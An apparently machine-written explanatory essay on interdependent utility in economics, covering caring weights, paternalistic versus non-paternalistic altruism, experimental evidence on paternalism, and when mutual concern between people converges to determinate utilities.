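# Interdependent utility functions and the problem of nested altruism

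## What does it mean for one person's utility to depend on another's?

Economists use interdependent utility functions to describe people who care about one another. An ordinary utility function ranks outcomes by what one person gets from them, such as food, income or leisure. An interdependent function also depends on what somebody else gets, or how well somebody else is doing. Economists have used such functions to study gifts within families, donations to charity, inheritance, and government projects that benefit people whose relatives are glad for them. A well-known difficulty arises when Alice's utility depends on Bob's and Bob's depends on Alice's. Each definition then refers to the other, and it is not obvious that the two together determine either person's utility.

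### Utility as a ranking

Suppose Alice prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. A utility function gives each drink a number, with higher numbers for the drinks she prefers. The numbers could be 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for water, or 300, 7 and −4, because only the order matters. Economists call this ordinal utility. It represents what Alice would choose but doesn't measure how much pleasure the tea gives her, a distinction that matters when she starts choosing things for other people.

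Cardinal utility adds information about the gaps between the numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that choices under risk can reveal those gaps, and Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the rule. The step from A to A′ is larger for Alice than the step from B to B′ exactly when she prefers an even gamble between A′ and B to an even gamble between B′ and A. Suppose the first step is from water to coffee and the second is from coffee to tea. The first gamble then gives her coffee either way, and the second is a coin toss between tea and water. If Alice prefers the certain coffee, the step from water to coffee is larger for her. Utilities of 10 for tea, 6 for coffee and 0 for water fit that choice, since 6 is more than the average of 10 and 0. If coffee were 3 instead, the order would be the same, but she would choose the coin toss. The zero and the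 unit of a cardinal scale are still arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Comparing one person with another

None of this connects Alice's numbers with Bob's. If a change adds 2 to Alice's utility and takes 3 from Bob's, the total falls by 1. If we multiply all of Alice's numbers by ten, she would still make the same choices, with or without risk, but the same change now raises the total by 17. Adding their utilities therefore requires the further assumption that one unit on Alice's scale represents the same amount of benefit as one unit on Bob's.

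Many economists have thought this assumption unjustified, because we know our own satisfactions by introspection and other people's only indirectly. Harsanyi names Lionel Robbins, writing in 1932, as a very influential opponent of comparing satisfaction between people. Harsanyi himself thinks the difficulty is exaggerated. Someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and asks which friend would enjoy it most is already making such a comparison. Harsanyi argues that common psychological laws link a person's circumstances and character to his or her utility, so a judgement about a friend is an estimate of something real, even if a poor one. He concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as deciding how much the admirers of a very esoteric kind of abstract art truly enjoy it. The argument seems good enough to show that comparisons can have meaning, but it does not supply the common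 unit, because nobody knows what the laws are.

Comparisons of utility between people can concern gains or levels. The question about the concert ticket concerns gains. So does utilitarianism, which aims for the largest sum of utilities and can ignore where each person's zero lies. John Rawls's principle judges a society by its worst-off members, so it involves comparing levels, at least in the version that measures how well off people are by utility. Harsanyi points out that a strict ordinalist may accept comparisons of levels but not of gains. If Alice's gains can be compared with Bob's, they can also be compared with one another through his, which makes her utility cardinal.

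Economists who want to avoid comparing utility between people use the Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no such change is available. The test compares each person's new position only with their own old one, so it needs no common unit, and ordinal utility is enough. But it can't be used to judge changes that make someone worse off, which include most of the changes people argue about.

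### Alice and Bob

Private utility, written v, measures how well a person does, leaving out any concern for others. Total utility, written U, represents how the same person ranks outcomes once that concern is included. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, trace a similar pair of terms to Paul Samuelson, who spoke of "first-level" and "second-level" utility. The simplest link between the two is a caring weight, a:

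U(Alice) = v(Alice) + a × v(Bob)

Alice is selfish if the weight is zero, and she values a unit of Bob's private utility as much as a unit of her own if the weight is one.

The split between v and U is possible only if a person's ranking of bundles for his own use stays the same whatever other people consume, as Bergstrom (1995) states in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*. If Bob wants a motorbike only when Alice has one, his preferences fail this condition, and he has no private utility function.

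Whether a change counts as a Pareto improvement can depend on whether it is judged by private or total utility, as one of Bergstrom's examples shows. Alice has five loaves and Bob has one. Each person's private utility is the natural logarithm of their number of loaves, so each extra loaf adds less than the one before. Their total utility is their own private utility plus half of the other's. (Bergstrom writes the two utilities as products. Taking logarithms and halving them gives the weighted sums used here without changing either person's ranking.) Alice's total utility starts at 1.61 and Bob's at 0.80. If Alice gives Bob a loaf, hers rises to 1.73 and his to 1.39. The gift is a Pareto improvement in total utility but not in private utility, because Alice has less bread. Giving a second loaf would raise Bob's total utility further but lower Alice's to 1.65, so she stops at one.

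The meaning of a weight of one half depends on the units. If we measure Bob's private utility in units half as large, its numerical value doubles, and Alice's weight must fall to one quarter to describe the same preferences. The weight primarily describes her choices, as the rate at which she will trade her own good for his. Reading it as "Alice cares half as much about Bob as about herself" brings back the assumption of a common unit.

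Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, raise a harder objection. Two utility functions that represent the same preferences for Bob can lead an altruist to different rankings, so his preferences alone do not determine what she will do. If Alice's private utility is 3 in outcome X and 5 in outcome Y, Bob's is 4 in X and 2 in Y, and she gives his utility a weight of one half, she prefers Y, by 6 to 5. If Bob's 4 is replaced with a 10, his ranking stays the same, but she now prefers X, by 8 to 6. Dziewulski and Woźny conclude that a theory of altruism should not use utility numbers, and they describe an altruist by a rule that takes the other person's preferences as input and returns her own. Their objection is decisive against weights on ordinal utility. It is weaker if Bob's scale is cardinal, because replacing the 4 with a 10 would then misdescribe which gambles he accepts, and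 Alice's weight can be adjusted to cancel any change of unit.

### Three things Alice might care about

So far Alice has cared about Bob's private utility. She might instead care about something he consumes, or about his total utility, which includes whatever he himself cares about. Caring about someone's total utility is nested altruism.

Suppose Bob has a daughter, Carol, and gives her private utility a weight of one half. Alice cares about Bob, also with a weight of one half, but has no direct concern for Carol. Alice can pay for six hot dinners for Bob, a crate of beer for Bob, or a school trip for Carol. Each option costs her the same and leaves her private utility at 10.

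| | Six dinners | Crate of beer | School trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's hot dinners | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's private utility | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Carol's private utility | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Bob's total utility | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Alice's total utility if she cares about Bob's dinners | **13** | 10 | 10 |
| Alice's total utility if she cares about Bob's private utility | 12 | **13** | 10.5 |
| Alice's total utility if she cares about Bob's total utility | 12 | 13 | **13.5** |

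Each version of Alice buys something different. The Alice who cares about how many dinners Bob eats buys him dinner, although he would rather have the beer. The Alice who cares about his private utility buys him the beer, although he would rather his daughter Carol went on the trip. Only the Alice who cares about his total utility pays for the trip, even though she doesn't care about Carol directly. In terms of private utilities, she ranks outcomes by v(Alice) + ½ v(Bob) + ¼ v(Carol), where the ¼ is Alice's ½ weight on Bob's total utility multiplied by Bob's ½ weight on Carol.

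The last step requires Carol. If Alice and Bob cared about each other's total utility and no third person's, with fixed weights whose product is below one, Alice would rank outcomes exactly as if she cared about Bob's private utility instead.

The right way to model this dependence varies with the people involved. Ray and Vohra observe that in one standard formulation people respond to others' income, wealth or consumption, while in part of the literature they respond to others' payoffs. They don't defend either as universal, since a person may envy a neighbour's economic position rather than any happiness the neighbour gets from it.

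### Negative weights

The weight can also be zero or negative. In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, Milchtaich (2012) interprets a positive weight on other people's payoffs as altruism, a negative weight as spite and a weight of zero as complete selfishness. With a negative weight, Alice will give up some of her own payoff to make Bob worse off.

In an example from Bergstrom, two people each own two units of a good, and each person's utility is his own holding minus the square of the other's. Each has a utility of 2 − 4 = −2. If each throws away three quarters of his holding, leaving half a unit, both utilities rise to ½ − ¼ = ¼, so destroying most of their property is a Pareto improvement in total utility.

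A fixed negative weight describes malice, the wish to harm someone for its own sake, better than it describes envy. A malicious person always minds Bob's good fortune, but an envious person may mind it only when Bob is ahead of her, so the weight has to change with their relative positions. Ray and Vohra's model allows a player to love and hate the same individual at different levels of payoff, so it can represent this change.

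### From Edgeworth to the 1970s

The caring weight is much older than the rest of this theory. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick had divided the pursuit of happiness into an egoistic kind, which seeks one's own, and a universalistic kind, which seeks everyone's. In *Mathematical Psychics*, the economist Francis Edgeworth (1881) replied that there are indefinitely many positions in between, where another's happiness "counts for a fraction". In a footnote on bargaining, he wrote that a party with own utility P, dealing with one with own utility Π, may in a calm moment maximise P + λΠ, where the fraction λ is a coefficient of effective sympathy. Edgeworth thought such sympathy already operated in domestic contracts and might one day do so in political ones. The formula is not circular, because λ applies only to the other party's own utility.

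Edgeworth also wrote that as the coefficients of sympathy rise, the contract curve narrows down to the utilitarian point, the settlement with the greatest total utility. The contract curve is the set of settlements from which neither party can gain unless the other loses. If Alice and Bob are both selfish, every division of their six loaves lies on the curve, from six for her to six for him. With coefficients of one half, her favourite division leaves her four loaves and his leaves her two, and both would prefer to move away from any division outside that range. With coefficients of one, they agree on three each.

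Formal work on altruism began only about ninety years later. Dziewulski and Woźny date it to the 1970s and to Theodore Bergstrom, Gary Becker and David Collard, among others, though they see an informal forerunner in Adam Smith. An early result came from Bergstrom (1970), in *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers*. If two people both wish a third one well, a gift from either of them also pleases the other, so the third person's income is like a public good for the first two. Becker's 1974 article brought altruism into the economics of the family. It contains the rotten kid theorem, which concerns selfish members of a household with a generous head, as Bergstrom (2005) explains in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*.

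### Altruism, sacrifice and motive

When Alice gives away a loaf, her total utility goes up, but that doesn't show that she was selfish. Her utility ranks outcomes by how much she prefers them, not by how they make her feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a parent who sets money aside so that young children will prosper long after the parent's death. The parent ranks their prosperity highly but will never experience it.

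Acting for another's benefit need not involve sacrifice. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket, who rings the box office so that someone else can have the seat, acts purely for another's benefit and loses nothing. Philosophers sometimes reserve a strong sense of "altruistic" for acts that the agent expects to reduce their own well-being. Alice's gift of the loaf qualifies because it lowers her private utility. A positive caring weight implies only that she would make some sacrifice if the benefit to Bob were large enough.

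The weight also doesn't show why Alice cares about Bob. Philosophers usually hold what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* calls the standard account, on which altruism requires an ultimate desire for another person's well-being, one that does not serve some further desire. Biologists use the word for behaviour that lowers an organism's own reproductive fitness and raises another's, which requires no mind. Social scientists often require only that Alice prefer to improve Bob's lot at some sacrifice to herself, even if she does so because she expects to enjoy his gratitude. Some of them call this preference altruism, and it is the kind that economists' utility functions describe. Alice may give Bob the same loaf whether she wants him fed or wants to be thanked, and an observer can tell which only where the two reasons lead to different choices, for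 instance when somebody else is about to feed Bob anyway.

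## Should an altruist give people what they want or what is good for them?

Alice can care about Bob and still refuse to give him what he asks for. Economists call her altruism non-paternalistic if her concern follows his ranking of outcomes, and paternalistic if she cares about what he consumes or does, whatever he prefers. So the Alice who counted Bob's dinners was a paternalist, and the Alices who cared about his private or total utility were not. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, make the same distinction, but they think concern for total utility is more faithful to non-paternalism because it captures Bob's preferences more fully.

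*J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green, 2019) defines non-paternalism precisely enough to test. It separates a person's interest, some measure of how well her own life is going, from her preferences, which may also take other people into account. Alice is non-paternalistic if she likes outcome X at least as much as Y whenever X serves her own interest at least as well and everybody else likes X at least as much. So she may oppose Bob's having a beer because she has to pay for it, but not merely because she thinks he should be eating dinner.

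The condition doesn't quite match the ordinary meaning of "paternalism". A perfectly selfish Alice satisfies it, since she considers only her own interest. A malicious person can violate it, as an example that Green takes from Amartya Sen shows. A prude would rather nobody read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Another man would like to read it, but would enjoy forcing it on the prude even more. Leaving the book unread would serve the man's own interest just as well as forcing it on the prude, and the prude would prefer it, so the man violates the condition. Hardly anyone would call him paternalistic, because in everyday speech a paternalist means well, which the economists' definition doesn't require.

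### Three hard cases

A four-year-old wants sweets for supper and her mother serves vegetables. The mother looks like a paternalist, but she may reply that she is following the ranking her daughter will have at thirty. If so, she would have to serve the sweets if she became convinced that the grown woman would rather have had them. If she would serve vegetables anyway, she cares about the diet itself. Whether she is a paternalist under the definition therefore depends on which of the child's rankings counts.

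Sending food instead of cash is paternalistic if the donor would still send food to someone who could use the cash and would rather have it. It can look paternalistic even when it isn't, because cash would buy the food or anything else. The donor may know that the local shops are empty, or doubt that the money would arrive.

The friend who wants to smoke is the most awkward of the three cases. If Alice refuses to buy Bob cigarettes because she hates the smell, she is only looking after herself. If Bob has told her that he is trying to stop, her refusal may be what he wants. Johannesson (2005), in *Comment on Botond Köszegi*, observes that people with a self-control problem would like the future price of smoking to rise. Rasmusen (2012) discusses a common argument for taxing vice, which treats the smoker as a series of selves and holds that the present one enjoys a cigarette that harms a later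 one. On that view, Alice sides with Bob's later self against his present one. She is clearly a paternalist only if Bob has thought it over and wants to smoke, and she still refuses for the sake of his lungs. People who care about others' safety but ignore their other wishes are paternalists in the same way, which matters when governments decide how much a safer road is worth.

### Why non-paternalism suits markets

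Much of welfare economics relies on two theorems. The first is that a competitive market leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome. The second is that a market can reach any Pareto-optimal outcome if the government first makes the right lump-sum transfers between people. Both assume that people care only about their own consumption. In *Non-Paternalism and the Basic Theorems of Welfare Economics*, Archibald and Donaldson (1976) examined the theorems for people who also care about each other without paternalism.

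Suppose a dinner costs the same as a certain amount of beer, and Bob has divided his money between them as he likes best. Giving up that much beer for one more dinner would be a loss to him worth ten cents. If Alice cares about how many dinners he eats, she might value the swap at fifty cents. She could then pay him thirty cents to make it and both would gain, so the market outcome was not Pareto efficient. Giving Bob more money doesn't solve the problem, because he will still divide it according to the shop's prices, and Alice will still wish he ate more. He would need to face a lower price for dinner than everyone else does. If Alice instead cares about Bob's private utility, she has no reason to pay for the swap, since Bob would already have made it if it were worth making, and she can make him better off by giving him cash.

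Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) prove the general result in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* and credit an earlier version to a paper by Winter. They assume that each person's concern for others is a concern for the others' private utilities, and that any extra resources could be shared out so as to raise everyone's total utility. If a different allocation would raise everyone's private utility, then at least one such allocation would also raise everyone's total utility, so the original outcome is not Pareto optimal in total utility. Every optimum in total utility is therefore also an optimum in private utility, and the ordinary second welfare theorem applies to it.

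The assumption about sharing excludes extreme hatred. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe two people who each have a total utility equal to their own private utility minus twice the other's private utility. If they consume nothing, both have a total utility of zero. Their total utilities add up to the negative of their combined private utility, so any consumption pushes at least one of them below zero. Throwing everything away is therefore Pareto optimal, but no market will bring it about. Neither person is a paternalist, so non-paternalism is not enough by itself.

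The first welfare theorem can fail even when people are altruistic. Suppose two donors each have one unit of a good and a third person has none. Each donor values a unit held by the third person two thirds as much as a unit they keep. Neither gives, because a donor who gives a unit away loses one unit of utility and gains only two thirds. If both gave their units to the third person, each would have a utility of four thirds instead of one. They would need a binding agreement to do this, which a market doesn't provide.

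Paternalism makes less difference to what people buy for themselves. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that if Alice's ranking of bundles for her own use doesn't depend on what others have, she shops exactly as a selfish person would. Many paternalists meet this condition, since Alice can have strong views about what Bob eats without changing how she ranks meals for herself. In that case, we can't tell from her shopping whether she is selfish, generous or paternalistic.

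A paternalist's disapproval can also affect what counts as a Pareto improvement. If Bob's beer harms nobody but a neighbour disapproves of it, the beer lowers the neighbour's total utility, so it is not a Pareto improvement. John Stuart Mill thought such disapproval should not count. On his principle, as Green states it, a group may do what it likes so long as it doesn't damage the interests of anyone outside the group. Mill took this to permit more than the Pareto test does.

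Green proves that the two tests coincide if people are non-paternalistic and meet some further conditions. With one outsider, the proof takes a single step. Everyone else approves of the change and it doesn't harm the outsider's interest, so the outsider approves too, by the definition of non-paternalism. That step can fail with two outsiders, as Green shows with a four-person example, which can be pictured as four people sharing a thermostat. Two want it higher and two want it lower, but each would be better off with the opposite. Turning it up pleases the first two and serves the interests of the other two, so Mill's principle allows it even though the other two object. Both objectors still count as non-paternalistic, because the condition requires each to approve only if everyone else does, and the other objector does not. Green's further conditions exclude such cases by requiring, among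 other things, that people's interests can vary independently.

### Altruism as a response to someone's preferences

Dziewulski and Woźny compare one altruist with another before defining what an altruist is. They consider a parent whose choice affects both her and her child, and who knows exactly what the child prefers. Their altruist is a function from another person's preferences to her own, so the same mother may act on different rankings with different children.

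Most of their results concern parents with core preferences, a fixed ranking that the parent follows whenever the child is indifferent. Suppose the choice is the child's supper. The mother's core ranking is vegetables, pasta, sweets, and the child's ranking is pasta, sweets, vegetables. Four kinds of parent would act on these rankings:

| Parent | Ranking she acts on, best first | Pairs on which she sides with the child |
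|---|---|---|
| Contrarian: reverses the child's ranking | vegetables, sweets, pasta | 0 of 3 |
| Egocentric: keeps to her core ranking | vegetables, pasta, sweets | 1 of 3 |
| Compromising: adds her core ranks to the child's | pasta, vegetables, sweets | 2 of 3 |
| Conformist: adopts the child's ranking | pasta, sweets, vegetables | 3 of 3 |

One parent is more altruistic than another if the child likes her choices at least as much, whatever the child's preferences and whatever is on the menu. Dziewulski and Woźny's first theorem reduces this to a test on pairs of options. The more altruistic parent must side with the child on every pair where the less altruistic one does. If she failed to on some pair, the child would prefer the other parent's choice from a menu of just those two options. In the table, each parent sides with the child wherever the one above her does. The conformist is more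 altruistic than any other parent, and the contrarian is the least altruistic. Two egocentric parents with different core preferences can't be ranked, at least if children's tastes vary enough, because some child would prefer the first and another the second.

A parent is an altruist if she is more altruistic than the egocentric parent with the same core preferences. The second theorem shows that altruists are exactly the parents who obey the Pareto principle, which means they go along with any option that both the child and their own core preferences favour. Suppose a mother's core preferences and her child both favour pasta over sweets. The egocentric mother then sides with the child, so any more altruistic mother must too. The contrarian mother serves sweets, so she is not an altruist. Conversely, a mother who respects every such agreement sides with the child wherever the egocentric mother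 does, which is the test for being more altruistic.

In a third theorem, Dziewulski and Woźny show that among altruists with the same core preferences, the more altruistic one acts on a ranking further from those preferences. The compromising mother reverses one pair in her core ranking, while the egocentric mother reverses none. They also derive a prediction that an observer could check, which is that an altruist who ever overrules a child to serve vegetables instead of sweets will never refuse vegetables to a child who prefers them.

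Two applications, gifts and pocket money, show what the definition adds. When the parent's core preference is only for her own money, a more altruistic parent gives more, even if the recipient has unusual tastes. But a spiteful parent may also give a lot if the recipient feels guilty about large gifts, so the size of a gift can be a poor measure of kindness. With pocket money, the more altruistic parent again gives more if parent and child agree about what the parent buys for the household. If they disagree, she might give less cash and compensate by buying what the child wants.

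The theorem is elegant, but its condition for altruism is very weak. The egocentric mother also obeys the Pareto principle, so she counts as an altruist even though she would serve the same supper whatever her child wanted. Dziewulski and Woźny accept this and note that she also counts as an antagonist. They call her a paternalist, but the usual sense of the word is broader and would also cover the compromising mother, who listens to her child but still puts vegetables above sweets against the child's wishes.

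With two people, Green's condition has almost the same form as this Pareto principle. Green requires Alice to go along with what Bob wants if it is no worse for her interest, and Dziewulski and Woźny require it if it is no worse by her core preferences. An interest in Green's sense is about one's own life, but core preferences can include opinions about what somebody else should eat for supper. So the theorem separates altruists from spiteful people, but a mother who insists on vegetables can easily count as an altruist.

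### What people do with other people's choices

Real donors are often paternalists. *Is Altruism Paternalistic?* (Jacobsson, Johannesson and Borgquist, 2007) describes an experiment in which subjects could help a smoker with diabetes. The patient was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the market price. If the patches cost 100 and he would pay only 60, for example, he would rather have 100 in cash, so a non-paternalistic donor should send cash. Yet subjects who could give only patches donated 40% more on average than subjects who could give only money. When subjects could give either, more than 90% of donations were patches.

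The result also held when food stamps replaced money and when exercise replaced patches. Food stamps are harder to trade for cigarettes, so the donors' choices probably weren't due to a fear that the patient would use the money to buy cigarettes. The experiment doesn't show whether donors valued the patient's health for its own sake or thought that he would thank them later.

In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels studied why people restrict others' choices. In Cologne, 303 subjects decided which of three payment options another participant, the Chooser, would be allowed to have. One menu offered €15 in six months; €2 at once and €12 in six months; or €4 at once and €2 later. The subjects' own pay didn't depend on what they allowed. They could write to the Chooser or mark an option as inadvisable, so they didn't have to remove an option to express an opinion.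 The Chooser ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one couldn't spare him temptation.

Subjects still removed the least patient option 33% of the time, against 12% for the middle option and 5% for the most patient one. About 38% of subjects never removed anything. When subjects did remove something, they judged the smaller menu better for the Chooser 65% of the time and worse 26% of the time, so most of the restrictions seem to have been well meant.

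In the experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues, subjects mostly projected their own preferences onto Choosers. The more patient a subject was with her own money, the more patience she demanded of others. Subjects also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own, so a patient subject expected her strict limit to stop people about as often as an impatient subject expected a lax limit to. Subjects did consider what Choosers wanted, and imposed more patience on those who called themselves impatient and regretted it than on those who were impatient and content. They were not intervening to counter the pull of immediate cash, since they intervened just as much when every payment was delayed by a week and no option offered money on the day.

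Training in economics does not seem to make people less paternalistic. Carlsson, Kataria and colleagues (2011), in *Doing good with other people's money*, ran a charitable-giving experiment with students of economics, environmental economics and environmental social science. The students were generally willing to let others choose freely, within limits. The economics students were no less likely than the rest to restrict others' choices, even though economists usually assume that consumers are the best judges of what they want.

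### When the recipient is mistaken

Suppose Bob asks for a slice of cake, not knowing that it contains nuts, to which he is allergic. If Alice gives it to him, he will fall ill, an outcome he ranks near the bottom. Granting his request would serve his preferences badly, which is a good reason to interfere. It is a weaker reason to be a paternalist in the economists' sense, because Bob is wrong only about which outcome the cake will bring, and Alice still follows his ranking of outcomes when she takes it away.

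Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, put the same problem to more than 14,000 Americans. Each was paired with a person who had to choose between a safe $4 and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The participants knew that this person had the odds wrong and was going to gamble, but would have taken the $4 if he had understood them. Some participants could correct the mistake and leave him to choose, and about 85% did so. Others could only take the choice away and give him the $4. About a third did, and the rest let him gamble on a false belief. It made little difference whether he had miscalculated or someone had misinformed him.

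Indifference explains little of that restraint. When participants in another treatment had to assign him one of the two options, about 70% gave him the $4. Bartling and colleagues estimate that 34% of participants want him to have what he would prefer but won't take away his choice to make that happen. Another 35% would use either method. About 18% judge his welfare by some standard other than his own preferences, which makes them the clearest paternalists in the sample.

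Instead of overruling Bob, Alice can tell him about the nuts. He can then put the cake down, or explain that he outgrew the allergy years ago. Bartling's participants had reliable information about the other person's true preferences, but Alice usually has to guess, and the Cologne subjects based their guesses on themselves. When the recipient is an adult who can understand the facts, telling him seems better to me than overruling him, because overruling adds little and prevents him from correcting Alice if she is wrong.

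Information is less useful to people who already have it, such as a smoker who has read the warnings. If he wants to stop, Alice can offer to hide his cigarettes, a restriction he would then be choosing himself. Milder tools, such as a waiting period, slow a decision down but leave it open. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experiment on such rules, concludes that policy tools can complement each other because they affect different groups of decision-makers. None of this helps the mother of the four-year-old, who can't explain nutrition to her daughter or ask what her daughter will want at thirty. She has to guess at preferences that don't exist yet, and will probably start from her own.

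## Does caring about people who care about you lead to an infinite regress?

When Alice cared about Bob and Bob cared about his daughter Carol, the chain of concern ended with Carol, who cared about nobody else. If Bob also cares about Alice's total utility, the chain becomes a loop. Simon and colleagues discuss an example from Bell and Keeney in which a couple have dinner. She enjoys her meal, which makes him happier, which makes her happier, and so on without end. These endless increases have a finite sum if the couple's concern for each other is moderate. Bell and Keeney, however, concluded that an altruist's utility should include only other people's private utility, because they thought including anything more would count benefits twice and require endless comparisons.

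### The two-person case

Let Alice be person 1 and Bob person 2. Each person's total utility is their own private utility plus a weight times the other's total utility:

U₁ = v₁ + aU₂

U₂ = v₂ + bU₁

Substituting Bob's equation into Alice's gives

U₁ = (v₁ + av₂) + abU₁

Alice's total utility still appears on the right, now with the factor ab in front of it. We can replace it with the whole right-hand side again, and keep going. After n replacements,

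U₁ = (v₁ + av₂) × [1 + ab + (ab)² + … + (ab)ⁿ] + (ab)ⁿ⁺¹U₁

Each power of ab stands for one more trip around the loop from Alice to Bob and back. If ab lies between −1 and 1, the last term shrinks towards zero. The terms in square brackets form a geometric series, in which each term is the previous one times ab, and their sum approaches 1/(1 − ab). So

U₁ = (v₁ + av₂)/(1 − ab)

and, by the same steps, U₂ = (v₂ + bv₁)/(1 − ab). This is the reduced form, the same preferences written with private utilities only.

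Moving abU₁ to the left-hand side and dividing by 1 − ab gives the same formula in one line. This works for any value of ab except 1, so it gives an answer even when the series has no sum, which causes problems later.

Suppose Alice's weight is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.4, and their private utilities are 10 and 6. Each person's total utility starts equal to their private utility. In each later round, both people update their totals using the other's total from the round before.

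| Round | Alice's total utility | Bob's total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 13 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 15.6 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 | 12.24 |
| 5 | 16.12 | 12.4 |
| Limit | 16.25 | 12.5 |

The limit matches the formula, which gives (10 + 3)/0.8 = 16.25 and (6 + 4)/0.8 = 12.5. The remaining error falls to a fifth every two rounds, because a change that passes from Alice to Bob and back is multiplied by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

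The product ab does not depend on the units of utility. Halving Bob's unit halves Alice's weight on him, as before, but it also doubles his weight on her, so the product stays the same. We can therefore tell whether the regress converges without deciding how to compare Alice's benefits with Bob's.

The loop doesn't change how Alice ranks outcomes, because dividing every outcome's v₁ + 0.5v₂ by 0.8 leaves their order the same. It does turn 16 units of private utility into 28.75 units of total utility, which looks like the double counting that worried Bell and Keeney. Simon and colleagues avoid this inflation by making the weights in each equation add up to one. If Alice gives half the weight to her own private utility and half to Bob's total utility, and he does the same, her total is two thirds of her private utility plus one third of his. With private utilities of 10 and 6, the totals are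 8.67 and 7.33, which lie between the two private figures.

Simon and colleagues show that two people whose happiness depends on each other's don't end up with identical preferences, so even a devoted couple can disagree about where to eat. As long as both give some weight to their own private utility, their total utilities are equal only for outcomes in which their private utilities are equal too.

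### When the equations go wrong

Ray and Vohra collect three examples in which interdependent utilities cause problems. In one, from David Pearce, each person's utility is 1 plus the other's. Alice's utility must be one unit higher than Bob's, and Bob's one unit higher than Alice's, but no pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. If the two adjust round by round, both utilities rise by one each round without end.

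Removing the 1 produces the opposite problem. Suppose Alice and Bob are lovers who care about nothing except each other's total utility, so that U₁ = U₂ and U₂ = U₁. Any shared value satisfies both equations, whether 5 or −1,000, and nothing about their circumstances favors one value over another. They are like two people choosing a restaurant who each want only to go where the other wants to go.

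Both examples have ab = 1. The equation for Alice then becomes 0 × U₁ = v₁ + av₂, which has no solution unless the right-hand side is zero, in which case it has infinitely many. Lowering the weights does not solve the problem for the lovers. If each total is half of the other's, the only solution is zero for both in every outcome, so they are indifferent between all outcomes.

For total utilities to be determined, somebody must have a private concern. Simon and colleagues find that, when the weights add up to one, one such person is enough for a couple. If Bob cares only about his own dinner and Alice cares only about Bob, both totals equal Bob's private utility. In a larger group, every chain of concern has to reach someone with a private concern. If Carol has interests of her own but also cares about the two lovers, who care only about each other, her total utility is as undetermined as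 theirs.

In Ray and Vohra's second example, each person's utility is the square root of the other's, so both can be at zero or both at one. They interpret this as a couple who could be happy together or unhappy together in the same circumstances. Adjustment in rounds favours the happy solution. If both start at 0.01, they move to 0.1, then 0.32, then 0.56, and on towards one. They stay at zero only if they start there. The caring weight in this example depends on the level of utility, because a small improvement in one person's utility has an enormous effect on the other's near zero but only half its own size near one.

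The third example has exactly one solution, but a perverse one. Suppose each person's private utility equals what they consume, x, and each gives the other's total utility a weight of 2. The formula gives

U₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3

If Alice and Bob both consume three units, each has a utility of −3. If they consume nothing, both utilities rise to zero. Pearce objected that no plausible process of adjustment leads to this answer. If Alice loses one unit of consumption, her utility should fall by 1 at first. Bob's then falls by 2, which lowers hers by another 4, and the falls keep getting larger. Yet according to the formula, her utility rises by a third. Her successive losses are 1 + 4 + 16 and so on, which has no finite sum, but the expression 1/(1 − ab) still gives it the value −⅓.

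The algebra is correct, but it describes two people who each want both of them to have as little as possible, rather than the loving couple the weights were meant to describe.

Strong mutual hatred has a similar effect. Ray and Vohra credit Bergstrom with the story of Hatfield and McCoy, who enjoy whiskey but hate each other, so each puts a weight of −2 on the other's total utility. The product of their weights is again 4. In the only solution, another unit of whiskey for Hatfield lowers his own total utility by 1/3 and raises McCoy's by 2/3.

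To exclude all these cases, Ray and Vohra require a system to be coherent, meaning that it has exactly one solution for every outcome and does not explode. They test for explosion by starting from very large utilities, positive or negative, and applying the equations once. The largest absolute value must be smaller afterwards. Neither requirement implies the other, because the square-root system passes the explosion test but has two solutions, while the system for the couple with weights of 2 has one solution but explodes.

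A drawback of the explosion test is that its result can depend on the units used to measure utility, as *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows with unequal weights. If Alice's weight is 2 and Bob's is ¼, the couple fails the test because one weight is above one. But the product of the weights is only ½, so the series converges to an unremarkable solution, in which Alice's total is 2v₁ + 4v₂ and Bob's is ½v₁ + 2v₂. If we measure Bob's utility in units a third as large, the weights become ⅔ and ¾, and the same couple passes.

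### Three or more people

With more people, it helps to write the caring weights as a square table, or matrix, called A. The entry in row i and column j is the weight that person i gives to person j's total utility, and the diagonal is zero because nobody counts themselves twice. All the equations together become

U = v + AU

where U and v list everyone's total and private utilities. The solution is U = (I − A)⁻¹v. Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the exponent −1 means the inverse, the matrix counterpart of dividing by 1 − ab. If the regress converges, the inverse equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on. The matrix A contains direct concern, A² contains concern at one remove, such as Alice's interest in Carol through Bob, and each further power adds another step.

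Pearce used the Hawkins–Simon condition to guarantee a sensible solution for altruists. Economists first applied the condition to industries that supply one another. Making steel takes coal, and mining coal takes steel. The two industries can supply anyone else only if producing a ton of steel uses up less than a ton of steel, counting the steel that went into the coal. Similarly, when Alice's utility rises by one unit, the effect on other people's utility must raise her own by less than one further unit.

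Formally, the determinant of I − A (a number calculated from the matrix) must be positive, and it must remain positive after removing any set of people from the group. For two people, this means 1 − ab > 0. For three people, the determinant of the full matrix is 1 minus the sum of the products of the weights around each loop of two or three people.

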